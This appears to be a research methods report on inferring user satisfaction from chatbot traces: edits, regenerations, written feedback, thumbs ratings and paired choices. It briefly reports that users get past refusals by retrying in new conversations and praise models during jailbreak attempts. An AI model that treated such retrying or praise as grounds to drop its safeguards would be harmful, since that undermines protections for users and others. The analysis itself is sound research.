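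A man asks how to open a locked filing cabinet, and the model says it can't help with bypassing locks. Twelve seconds later he edits the prompt to add that the cabinet is his and he has lost the key. The model then explains what to do, and he asks which screwdriver he needs. The edit is coded as refusal because the model refused the first prompt and the added information addresses its reason for refusing, although the difference in wording alone would suggest a changed request. Whether the model was right to refuse is a separate judgement.

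A student asks whether a contract signed by a 17-year-old is binding and gets a complete, 300-word answer. After two minutes, long enough to read it all, the student regenerates it with the same model, gets a similar answer and closes the chat. The student may have doubted the first answer, wanted a simpler explanation or hoped for a second opinion on something important, so the regeneration is coded as unclear. If the first answer was wrong, a study of errors should include this case, but researchers cannot identify it from the trace.

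### Written feedback

Users can also say what was wrong, which gives coders more information. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such messages into five categories, four of them negative. One of the researchers coded the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. After filtering, 223 conversations remained, of which 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback. The examples in the table are invented replies to a wrong answer about the last Sunday train from York to Leeds.

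| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks again, often in other words | "When does the last York to Leeds train leave on a Sunday?" | 37 |
| Point out an error, with a correction | Says what is wrong or how to fix it | "No, that's the Saturday time." | 18 |
| Point out an error, without a correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's wrong." | 13 |
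| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Is that the direct train?" | 24 |
| Praise | Confirms or thanks | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

The first category, rephrasing, is the closest to a prompt edit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues observe that a user who rephrases ignores the previous answer and asks again as though the conversation were starting over. Someone with an edit button can do the same by changing the original prompt. The same complaint may therefore appear as a rephrasing in one person's archive and as an edit in another's, so a study that counts only edits will overestimate the satisfaction of people who prefer to type a reply.

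The other negative categories are more informative because the user gives a reason or at least expresses a judgement, but they don't always identify a fault. A follow-up paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The message reads as a correction, but the first request didn't say the recipe had to be vegan. When the researchers asked a model which pieces of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, it selected only 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the model's verdicts in a sample of 165. Roughly half of the feedback therefore seems to have reflected what one person wanted, and much of it would count as a changed request in the scheme above.

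The idea that rephrasing signals a failure is older than chatbots. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, used it to train Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. If a user rephrased a command and the second attempt went through without trouble, the system used its interpretation of the second as the correct interpretation of the first. That is reasonable for a command like "play a song by Taylor Swift", where the user has a definite intention.

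The same logic works in a controlled task. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people described abstract shapes to a model until it had selected the right ones. The model then judged from their later messages whether each of its moves had gone well, and was retrained on the results. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. But a rewording in this game nearly always means that the model hasn't understood, because the speaker has a fixed set of shapes to get across. In an open conversation, it can also mean that the user's goal has changed.

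### How often users give feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' codes don't cover every message in a conversation, so Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a faulty annotation.

Two of the researchers coded about 54 of the conversations independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

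κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 85% of messages and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Liu and colleagues report the same kappa for deciding whether a message contains feedback, 0.74 for separating praise, negative feedback and no feedback, and 0.60 for using all five categories plus a label for no feedback. Trained people can thus agree fairly well that a user is reacting to an answer, and somewhat less well on the kind of reaction. They will probably find it even harder to agree on the reasons for a silent regeneration, so a study should report kappa for each code separately.

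Feedback was very common in later messages:

| User message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The share clearly grows in LMSYS, but in WildChat it is high from the start. Only 32 of the 74 LMSYS conversations reached a third user message, and people who were satisfied after one answer had less reason to continue, so the growth doesn't show that answers get worse as a conversation goes on. The messages in the last row also come from few conversations, because one long conversation can supply many of them.

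The share of messages counted as feedback depends heavily on how feedback is defined. In Jin and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, repeats, attempts to refine a request and praise together make up about 45% of the messages after the first. In the 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues coded by hand, feedback makes up 92%. The samples may explain part of the gap, but the coding rules also differ. Jin and colleagues would code a substantially reworked request as a new request, whereas Liu and colleagues could well code it as negative feedback. Researchers need to settle such cases with examples in the coding manual before they start coding.

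### Automatic detection

Coding 100,000 conversations by hand is impractical, so Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. On the densely annotated conversations, its precision for feedback of any kind was 61.1% and its recall was 35.9%, so it missed nearly two in three of the messages that contained feedback. Recall was 69.2% in an easier test, where the researchers cut each conversation to one exchange and the user's next message.

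A precision of 61.1% may sound adequate, but it has to be compared with the share of all messages that contain feedback. The detailed results for the dense test divide the messages as follows:

| | Contains feedback | No feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24.1% | 15.3% | 39.4% |
| Not flagged | 43.1% | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Total | 67.2% | 32.8% | 100% |

By these figures, 67% of all the messages contain feedback, as do 71% (43.1 / 60.6) of those the model did not flag. A researcher would therefore have found feedback more often by picking messages at random than by relying on the flags.

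Other tables in the same paper imply different totals. The counts by turn imply that 83% of messages after the first contain feedback, while the results for three categories imply that only about a quarter do. If the true share were a quarter, a precision of 61% would be a real improvement on chance. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures, so its results can't show how the detector would perform on donated conversations. A team would have to code its own random sample and test the detector on it.

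The earlier detector, by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, was no more reliable. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 that the researcher had marked. Some of its mistakes were debatable. In one case, a chatbot explained that it was a language model, and the user then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector labelled this a request for clarification, while the researcher coded it as a new question.

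Both studies compare a detector with outside readers, but Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. The team tested how well software could identify these messages, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score 17.8%. The best method scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's next message.

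One of the smaller models did almost as well when it saw only the chatbot's answer (32.0%) as when it saw only the user's reply (33.1%). People evidently express little of their dissatisfaction in their next message, or at least little that these methods can detect. In one case, the chatbot explained how to add a search function and the user replied with a line of code. GPT-5.1, which saw both texts, interpreted the abrupt reply as dissatisfaction, though the user had reported none. Coders could make the same mistake with the scheme's fifth observation, what the user did next, so it shouldn't determine a code by itself.

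### Repeats in other conversations

So far we have assumed that the second attempt is in the same conversation as the first. Deshmukh and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. WildChat's story prompts have no markers showing that one revises another, so the team reconstructed the links from the text.

The researchers kept English prompts of at least 20 words and used a language model to identify 275,635 requests for stories. They split each prompt into trigrams, which are overlapping sequences of three words or other tokens. They then compared prompts by Jaccard similarity, the number of trigrams two prompts share divided by the number that occur in either. They put pairs that scored at least 0.5 on the first 300 tokens in the same cluster. Within a cluster, each prompt's parent was the most similar earlier prompt. Removing weak links left 24,291 edit trees. Unlike the message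 trees in an export, these are reconstructions. Two people checked 100 pairs of prompts and agreed with the clustering every time, but half of the pairs matched a prompt with one from outside its cluster, and most of those would be easy to tell apart.

Of the prompts identified as revisions of an earlier prompt, 94.2% revised one from a different conversation. Searching only within conversations would therefore find 5.8% of these revisions.

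The repeats that a count confined to one conversation misses may also differ from the ones it finds. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the previous text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an ordinary answer. Among users who tried repeating a refused prompt both ways, a new conversation got past the refusal 28% of the time and the same conversation 7%. Users who learn this have good reason to start a new conversation, and if they do, the count will miss repeats after refusals in particular. A repeat is still weak evidence of a refusal. If 23% of answers were refusals, the study's rate for explicit prompts, about 39% of the repeats would follow one.

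Deshmukh and colleagues count identical repeats as regenerations. With an export archive, it is better to code the two separately because their contexts differ. A regeneration answers the prompt again from the same point in the conversation, while a prompt sent again as a new message is answered with everything the user has said since as context. One student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* tells ChatGPT, "thats wrong its A. So imma ask u again after this". If ChatGPT then answers A, the second answer is not an independent check on the first, because the student had already told it the answer was A.

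Researchers using donated archives can search for repeated prompts more easily than the WildChat team could. Each archive belongs to one account, whereas WildChat identifies users only by hashed IP addresses, which the team found unreliable. A script can compare each prompt with the donor's earlier prompts across all conversations and pass similar pairs to a coder.

The similarity measure can miss matches between short prompts. Suppose the baker first typed "What is 350 degrees Farenheit in Celsius?" and then corrected the spelling. Each version has five trigrams, and three of them contain the misspelt word. The two versions therefore share two trigrams out of eight, a similarity of 0.25, so the 0.5 threshold would reject an obvious match. Counting the letters that changed, which is one in this example, works better for prompts of fewer than 20 words. Neither method will find a rephrasing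 that uses entirely different words, so the count of repeats is a minimum.

The 94.2% figure shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT. The study left out requests within a conversation to revise the story, such as "make it about a cat", and including them would lower the share. A few people also account for much of the data. The median user has one edit tree, but one user has 5,560, nearly a quarter of the total. WildChat's site may also have treated an edited prompt as a new conversation, whereas ChatGPT creates a branch within the existing one.

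WildChat's users may also be unusual. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that some were more technically minded than most people or wanted to hide their identity while sending prompts that break the rules. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that comparisons between WildChat and a collection of publicly shared chats mix differences in how the data was gathered, where the users live and which models they had. A comparison with donated ChatGPT histories would have similar problems. Researchers with donated archives can avoid that comparison and measure the share directly by running the search once within conversations and once across them, and reporting both counts for each donor.

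## Interpreting thumbs ratings and paired choices

### What a thumbs rating refers to

A user who clicks the thumb under an answer may be rating that answer, the whole conversation or the product. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help with a letter to his landlord and gives the last draft a thumbs-down. He may be rating the draft itself because it contains a wrong date or because he dislikes its legal tone. If he has already asked four times for a shorter letter, he may be rating the whole conversation. If the draft took a minute to appear or lost its paragraph breaks, he may be rating the product.

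The archive records a thumbs rating the same way whether the user was judging the answer's content, its style, the conversation or the product, so coders need the context. The next message may contain the complaint, an earlier one may contain an instruction that the model ignored, and the timestamps may show a long wait. Coders can then assign the rating to one of these four targets or mark it as unclear, though even a rating of the content is only the user's opinion.

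Some archives may include written comments next to the ratings, and a team should keep them. A comment such as "wrong date" shows what that user meant. But writing a comment takes more effort than clicking, so researchers shouldn't assume that users who only clicked had the same reasons. If a product offers a fixed list of reasons, the user's selection also depends on the list. Someone who wants to complain about flattery will have to pick the nearest option if the list doesn't include it.

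Researchers will usually have only a thumbs rating. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots so little detailed feedback, cites earlier work that found thumbs ratings and short replies to be noisy, sparse and skewed towards simple acceptance or rejection.

### How often people rate answers

Few published figures show how often people rate chatbot replies. *Reading Between the Lines* gives one for Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks between March and May 2025, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%. That is roughly one rating for every two developers, even though the sample included only people who had made more than ten requests. The paper attributes the low rate to people having little motivation to interrupt their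 work.

A professional at work may rate more or less often than someone planning a holiday, so 0.6% is only a rough guide for ChatGPT, but it helps when planning a study. If 100 donors have 2,000 answers each and rate 0.6% of them, the study will have 1,200 ratings. If 14% of those are negative, it will have 168 thumbs-down ratings to divide among refusals, errors, sycophancy and everything else.

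Coding the other 198,800 answers as neutral would be a mistake, because an unrated answer may still have annoyed the user. In the Google data, automatic sentiment analysis classed about 7% of all the developers' messages as negative, or about 2,500. Human coders agreed with 85% of the negative labels they checked. Users had rated only about 200 answers in total, so at least 2,300 of the negative messages followed an unrated answer.

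A user who leaves an answer unrated may have been delighted with it and closed the tab, or may never have noticed the buttons. Unrated answers should be recorded as missing values in the dataset, and "neutral" should be used only when the user said something neutral.

### The balance of up and down

Most ratings are positive. OpenAI examined about 60,000 rated ChatGPT answers from June 2024 to June 2025 and found that 86% of the ratings were thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, reports 75.7% thumbs-up in 42,857 samples from October 2024 and warns that the raters are self-selected.

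Different people rated ChatGPT and Claude, and OpenAI counted only ratings where the user went on to send another message, so these figures don't show that people liked ChatGPT more than Claude. The 86% excludes anyone who gave a thumbs-down and then left the conversation. Neither figure is a success rate for the answers, because nobody knows how users would have rated the unrated ones.

OpenAI also compared the ratings with quality labels from GPT-5, which used an undisclosed prompt to classify each interaction as good, bad or unknown from the user's next message. After a thumbs-up, a good label was 9.5 times as likely as a bad one. After a thumbs-down, good and bad were about equally likely. The unknown cases were split roughly evenly between the two ratings.

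The thumbs-down result is the more surprising one, and the large number of thumbs-up makes it matter more. Take 1,000 rated answers with the same proportions and leave out the unknown cases:

| | Next message good | Next message bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 778 | 82 | 860 |
| Thumbs-down | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

More than half of the bad messages (82 of 152) follow an answer that the user rated positively. A researcher who looked only at thumbs-down ratings would miss these 82 messages, and one who looked only at the next message would miss half of the thumbs-down ratings.

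Either measure could be inaccurate. A user may click thumbs-down and then politely ask for a correction, which the classifier could label as a good interaction. The classifier is also unreliable. On 149 messages from WildChat, its kappa with the majority of the human annotators was 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.27. The annotators' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, with a kappa of 0.20. They saw the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of what came before, but not the chatbot's answer. OpenAI takes the low figures as evidence that satisfaction is hard to infer from text.

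The Google study found a somewhat clearer link, but only 32 messages had both a thumb and a positive or negative sentiment label. The association was statistically significant (χ² = 7.98), and for a two-by-two table of that size it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. A thumb and the next message are therefore related, but not closely enough to use one in place of the other.

### Learning from thumbs with SPUR

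Researchers can also use the rated conversations to learn how satisfied and dissatisfied people write, and then look for the same patterns where nobody clicked. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, call their version of this idea SPUR. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations with a thumbs-up and lists up to three ways in which each user expressed satisfaction. It does the same for dissatisfaction in conversations with a thumbs-down.

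2. GPT-4 condenses these lists, batch by batch, into a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction and ten signs of dissatisfaction.

3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each sign is present. An absent sign scores 0, and a present one scores from 1 to 10 according to how much it probably affected the user's satisfaction.

The final score is the sum of the satisfaction scores minus the sum of the dissatisfaction scores, so it can range from −100 to 100. If a user thanks the chatbot (6), asks a follow-up question (4) and points out an error (7), the conversation scores 6 + 4 − 7 = 3.

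Lin and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They learned the rubric from 400 of them (0.8%) and tried to predict the thumbs ratings in another 80%. They measured success by a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 when every prediction is right. SPUR scored 75.4, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 without a rubric, but it beat a simple statistical model based on the text, which scored 73.3, by only about two points.

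SPUR's main attraction is that people can read its rubric, but the items need careful interpretation. It counts follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for something the answer left out as negative feedback. Many messages could be either. "What about the Sunday trains?" may come from someone who is curious or from someone who had already asked about Sunday and didn't get an answer.

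SPUR also applies each thumbs rating to the whole conversation. If a user liked the first answer and gave the sixth a thumbs-down, all six contribute to the dissatisfaction rubric. This makes the method unsuitable for identifying which answer contained an error, unless a team adapts it to single messages.

SPUR is also limited by its training data, which includes only conversations that somebody rated. It has no examples of ordinary, unrated conversations and no neutral class. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) had to add one by treating scores within a range around zero as neutral. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) keeps the older two-way choice, using a SPUR-style prompt that asks for a verdict of satisfied or dissatisfied and a confidence level. Applied to a donated archive, such a prompt would force a verdict on every request, even a routine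 one for a pancake recipe.

Rubrics don't transfer perfectly either. Lin and colleagues tested the Copilot rubric on three collections of task-based dialogues, such as hotel bookings, and rubrics learned from each collection did better than it by an average of 13%. A team with enough rated conversations should learn its own rubric, or at least test the borrowed one.

### Applying the rubrics to WildChat

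WildChat has no thumbs ratings, which makes it a natural place to use SPUR. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted SPUR's rubrics to nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. It used GPT-4 to look for these signs in each message instead of scoring whole conversations, because collecting training examples required knowing which answer had displeased the user.

GPT-4 found satisfaction in 5,447 of 148,715 multi-turn conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582. The two counts add up to the reported share of conversations with a signal, about 12.8%. A conversation with both signals would count twice in that sum, so the true share of flagged conversations lies between 9.1% and 12.8%.

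To check GPT-4's labels, four annotators coded 50 conversations, with at least two people on each. They settled their disagreements and then compared their agreed labels with GPT-4's.

| | Satisfaction | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between annotators | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Kappa between GPT-4 and the agreed labels | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4's precision | about 73% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4's recall | about 73% | 48.4% |

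An individual dissatisfaction label from GPT-4 is more trustworthy than an individual satisfaction label, even though kappa is higher for satisfaction. GPT-4 was right about five times in six when it marked a message as dissatisfied, but less than three-quarters of the time when it marked one as satisfied. Kappa is lower for dissatisfaction mainly because GPT-4 missed more than half of the dissatisfied messages.

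The precision, recall and kappa together are consistent with a test sample in which about 30% of messages expressed dissatisfaction. In 1,000 messages from such a sample, GPT-4 would flag 174, 145 of them correctly, and miss another 155 that expressed dissatisfaction. Those 155 are nearly one in five of the 826 messages it would not flag, so a missing label is poor evidence that the user was content, just as a missing thumbs rating is.

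GPT-4 flagged dissatisfaction in only 4.4% of the full collection's 628,467 utterances, compared with the roughly 17% that the test figures imply. Precision falls when dissatisfaction is rarer. In the example, GPT-4 wrongly flags 29 of the 700 messages without dissatisfaction, or about 4%. If it made such mistakes equally often in the full collection, they would make up a large share of the flags. Ordinary messages may be easier to classify, but the test can't confirm that. A team that uses this method should check a random sample of flagged messages from its own archives before it quotes a precision of 83%.

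The annotators also recorded why users were dissatisfied:

| Sign of dissatisfaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Asks for a revision or repeats a question | 50.4% |
| Points out a factual error | 18.6% |
| Expresses annoyance or anger | 9.6% |
| Wants a different style | 7.0% |
| Wants more detail | 5.5% |
| Has unrealistic expectations | 4.8% |
| Implies that the answer ignored the request | 3.9% |
| Doesn't engage with the chatbot's questions | 0.2% |

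Fewer than one in five signals concern facts, and those show only that the user alleged an error. Refusals have no separate category. A user who objects to one might fall under "unrealistic expectations", which covers people who do not accept the chatbot's limits, wording that is biased toward the chatbot. The satisfaction rubric also has an odd category, "getting there", for users who see an improvement but aren't fully satisfied. It accounts for 18.4% of the satisfaction signals.

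Readers can use these figures to compare the balance of positive and negative signals across studies. The last column leaves out neutral and unknown cases.

| Data | Signal | Positive share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2024 to June 2025 | Thumbs | 86% |
| Claude, October 2024 | Thumbs | 76% |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | Next message, OpenAI's classifier | Over 80% |
| WildChat | Messages, WildFeedback's rubrics | 23% |
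| Cider Chat, spring 2025 | Messages, sentiment analysis | About 12% |

People seem to click a thumb when they are pleased and type when they want something changed. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single product when they compared thumbs with written feedback from a week of Copilot use. OpenAI's classifier is the exception. Its prompt is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it counts a request for a revision as a bad interaction. Such requests make up half of the dissatisfaction in WildFeedback, so that choice alone could greatly change the balance of good and bad interactions. A study should report thumbs and written signals separately, because a combined satisfaction score would depend mostly on how many of each the archive contained.

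### What a paired choice measures

Paired choices remove one source of selection. The company decides when to ask for them, so a person who never clicks a thumb may still appear in the data.

The company may also ask some users more often than others, or ask mainly when it is testing a new model, and it decides which two answers to show. Users can also decline to choose. Suppose a company asks users to choose 1,000 times, and they skip the question 400 times, choose model A 360 times and choose model B 240 times. Model A wins 60% of the recorded choices. If everyone who skipped would have picked B, A's share would have been 36%, and if they would all have picked A, it would have been 76%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, because people may well skip when the answers look alike. If the skips are ties and count half for each model, A's share is 56%. A researcher needs the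 number of skips to make these adjustments, and an archive that records only completed choices doesn't include it.

A paired choice also ranks two answers without measuring how good either one is. If a baker asks for 350°F in Celsius and sees the answers 157 and 97, the baker may pick 157 because it is closer, though both are wrong. If the answers are "177" and "about 177", both are fine, but the baker still picks one over the other.

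The same problem affects thousands of choices. Suppose model A is wrong with probability *a* and model B with probability *b*. Suppose also that users always pick the correct answer when only one is wrong, and otherwise pick at random. The probability that A wins is then

P(A wins) = ½ + (*b* − *a*) / 2

Model A wins 55% of the choices if it is wrong 5% of the time and model B 15%, and also if the error rates are 45% and 55%. The choices can therefore reveal the difference between the error rates but not the rates themselves, and they can't show whether both models got worse between January and June.

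Even estimating the difference in error rates depends on generous assumptions. If users spot the wrong answer only half the time and otherwise guess, a gap of ten percentage points moves A's share of choices only from 50% to 52.5%. A difference in length or layout, which anyone can see, could easily have a larger effect.

### Whether a judge can replace the user's choice

It is unclear whether current archives include paired choices, so a team might instead use a language model to compare the versions of a regenerated answer. That would provide plenty of comparisons, but the model's choices might not match the user's.

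Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested such a judge in their 2026 paper. They used language models to insert flaws into good answers and then revise each flawed answer twice, once with feedback about the flaw and once without. One inserted flaw removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. In 205 cases, the stronger of their two revising models fixed the flaw only when it had the feedback. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the fixed version in 54.6% of those cases. Because it could also declare a tie, this figure isn't directly comparable to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, but it is a poor result when only one answer still has the flaw.

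With feedback from real conversations, the judge chose the revision that had apparently solved the user's problem in only 34% of 215 cases. That figure is less reliable because the same model also labeled which revisions had solved the problem, and its labels agreed poorly with human annotators' labels (kappa 0.24).

Human judges also struggle. Shi and colleagues gave annotators pairs of answers and a checklist of what the user had said they wanted, and the annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time. An outsider can check whether an answer is correct much more easily than they can work out which of two acceptable answers a particular person would have preferred.

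### Length and formatting

Most public evidence on paired choices comes from sites built for comparing models. In Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena.ai, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and ranks them. Liu and colleagues note that people go there to evaluate models, and that the conversations are shorter and include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat. Someone who is shown a paired choice in ChatGPT while writing a cover letter isn't there to evaluate models and may read the answers less carefully.

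Visitors to these sites tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) found this in its own votes and adjusts its rankings accordingly, as Arena.ai has done by default since May 2025. The adjustment uses four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and its numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. In simplified form, the model is

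P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(*r*A − *r*B + *s*))

where *r*A and *r*B are the ratings of the two models, and *s* is the advantage that A gets from its style. The fitting procedure estimates the ratings and the effects of style together from the votes. *RSI Arena* multiplies the ratings by 400, so a gap of 100 points means that the stronger model should win 64% of the votes when the styles are the same.

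Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers, which gives it an *s* of 0.2 (an invented value). A then wins 61% of the votes. Without the style term, the procedure would rate A 80 points higher than B.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same approach to Compar:IA, a comparison site backed by the French government. It uses about 137,000 votes in which one answer clearly won, covering 116 models. The study measures length, formatting and language features such as readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety, and puts them all into one ranking model because they overlap. A long answer usually has more bold text and more list items than a short one, so a study that looked only at bold text would attribute some of the effect of length to bold text.

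Many of the associations overlapped. The two most stable were with bold text and with a measure of vocabulary variety that depends relatively little on length. Length matters here because a simple ratio of different words to total words falls as a text gets longer and words start to repeat.

This doesn't prove that bold text itself wins votes, because voters weren't shown the same answer with and without it, and models that use more bold text may also give better answers. *What Wins a Vote?* makes a similar point about a 2024 analysis of LMArena. Adjusting for style changed the ranking, but the analysis couldn't show whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. A longer answer may be padded, or it may include a warning that the shorter one left out. If people prefer it for the warning, adjusting for length removes part of what the researcher hoped to measure.

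Someone with donated choices can run a simpler check by grouping the pairs by length. In an invented example, a team has 120 choices in which one answer praises the user's plan and the other doesn't.

| | Pairs | Praising answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Praising answer is longer | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Praising answer is shorter | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| All pairs | 120 | 72 (60%) |

Users seem to prefer praise, choosing it 60% of the time, but the praising answer was longer in two-thirds of the pairs. They chose it 70% of the time when it was longer and 40% when it wasn't. Weighting the two cases equally gives 55%, so half of the apparent preference for praise came from the mix of lengths. With only 120 choices, the remaining five points could easily be due to chance.

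### Position

Users may also favour whichever answer is on the left or comes first. The adjustments above don't measure the strength of this preference, because *RSI Arena* corrects for length and formatting, and *What Wins a Vote?* studies formatting, length and language. Its consequences are still easy to calculate, and depend on whether the product shuffles the order of the answers.

Suppose 80% of users read both answers and prefer the new model 70% of the time, while the other 20% always click on the left answer without reading either. If the order is random, the new model gets half of the careless clicks, and its share is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. This understates the preference but still shows the new model ahead. If the new model is always on the left, its share rises to 76%, and if it is always on the right, its share drops to 56%. If enough users always clicked on the left, a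 fixed order could reverse the result.

People who pick at random to dismiss the question pull every comparison towards 50%, whatever order the answers appear in. A narrow win in the records may therefore hide a clearer preference among people who read the answers.

If an archive records which side each answer was on, a team can test for a position effect. In 200 choices with no such effect, the left answer should win about 100 times, and the standard error of its share is 3.5 percentage points. A count of 112, or 56%, would be weak evidence of an effect, because chance alone would produce a deviation at least that large about one time in ten. If the archive doesn't record the sides, the team can't separate position from preference. Testers who are shown a paired choice on the test account should therefore also note which side each answer was on.

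### The two traces compared

| | Thumbs rating | Paired choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The user | The company, although the user may skip the question |
| What it applies to | One answer in the interface, but the user may be judging its tone, the whole conversation or the product | The difference between two answers to the same prompt |
| What a missing value means | The user didn't rate the answer, for whatever reason, or the donor withheld the ratings file | The product never asked, the user skipped the question, or the archive doesn't include the choice |
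| Which comparison it supports | Positive and negative ratings by the same people, if their rating habits stay the same | One answer against the other, or one model against another if the company pairs them fairly and shuffles the order |

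## Testing the traces against refusals and errors

### Refusals and complaints in chat logs

Users notice refusals more easily than errors or flattery, so traces should track refusals best. Liu and colleagues tested this idea with written feedback instead of clicks. They took 3,000 answers each from LMSYS and WildChat: 1,000 that drew negative feedback, 1,000 that drew praise and 1,000 chosen at random. To find the refusals, they turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and grouped similar answers.

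Refusals made up about 2.5% of the LMSYS answers and under 1% of the WildChat ones. Within each collection, the share was about the same whether users had complained about the answer, praised it or done neither. Liu and colleagues conclude that users tend to react to unsatisfactory answers rather than to refusals.

The test could have missed a sizeable difference because it relied on GPT-4o-mini's feedback labels, whose precision was about 61%. Suppose refusals made up 5% of the LMSYS answers that truly drew complaints, twice the usual share. If the other 39% of the negative group were mislabelled and had the usual refusal rate of 2.5%, the whole group's rate would be 0.61 × 5% + 0.39 × 2.5%, or about 4%. That is 40 refusals in 1,000, against 25 in the random group, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. In WildChat, where each group had fewer than ten refusals, a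 doubling would be even harder to detect.

The refusal counts may also be too low. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, had language models label refusals in the same two collections. In LMSYS, 9.5% of the answers from Vicuna-13B, which appears in more than half of the conversations, were refusals. Every reported rate for an LMSYS model was at least 6.3%. The samples differ because Kireyev kept only English conversations, but grouping similar texts may well miss partial or unusually worded refusals.

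The praise for improper compliance that Liu and colleagues found also shows up in the prompts. The researchers scored 6,000 prompts for toxicity, and in both collections those behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than the rest. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS came from attempts to jailbreak the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. In such a conversation, a thumbs-up may mean that the model should have refused but didn't.

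### Refusals in direct comparisons

Paired choices give a very different impression. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons using a classifier trained on hand-labelled refusals. According to Kireyev's summary, answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%. Ordinary answers won less than half presumably because voters could also declare a tie.

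An ethical refusal cites safety or social norms, as in "I can't help with that because it may be harmful". A technical refusal cites a limit of the system, such as a lack of live data. Kireyev points out that the 28-point gap doesn't measure the effect of refusing on votes, because Pasch didn't adjust for differences between the prompts. Even so, a win rate of 8% suggests that people mind refusals.

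Both results can hold because they measure different things. Pasch's figure shows how often a refusal wins when the user can see an alternative. Liu and colleagues' figure shows how many of the answers behind complaints were refusals. Suppose 25 of 1,000 answers are refusals, and users complain about 20% of the refusals and 20% of the other answers. They make 5 complaints about refusals and 195 about other answers. Refusals then account for 2.5% of the complaints, the same as their share of all answers, even if only two of the 25 refusals would have won a comparison with an alternative answer.

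People complain no more often about a refusal than about an ordinary answer. They regularly ask for changes to ordinary answers, and a person whose request has been declined may leave without complaining.

### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev measured how often people leave. The method relies on the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may refuse a prompt one time and answer the same prompt another time. For example, ten conversations with one version of GPT-4 open with the same request for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once.

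The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model labels the first answer in each conversation as a refusal or not.

2. For each refused conversation, a statistical model predicts from the prompt how likely the user would have been to send another message if the chatbot had answered.

3. The prediction is subtracted from what happened, which is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not.

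4. The average of these differences is the effect of refusing, after a correction based on answered conversations with similar prompts.

In one of the *Encanto* refusals, the predicted chance of another message was 29% and the user left, so the difference was −0.29.

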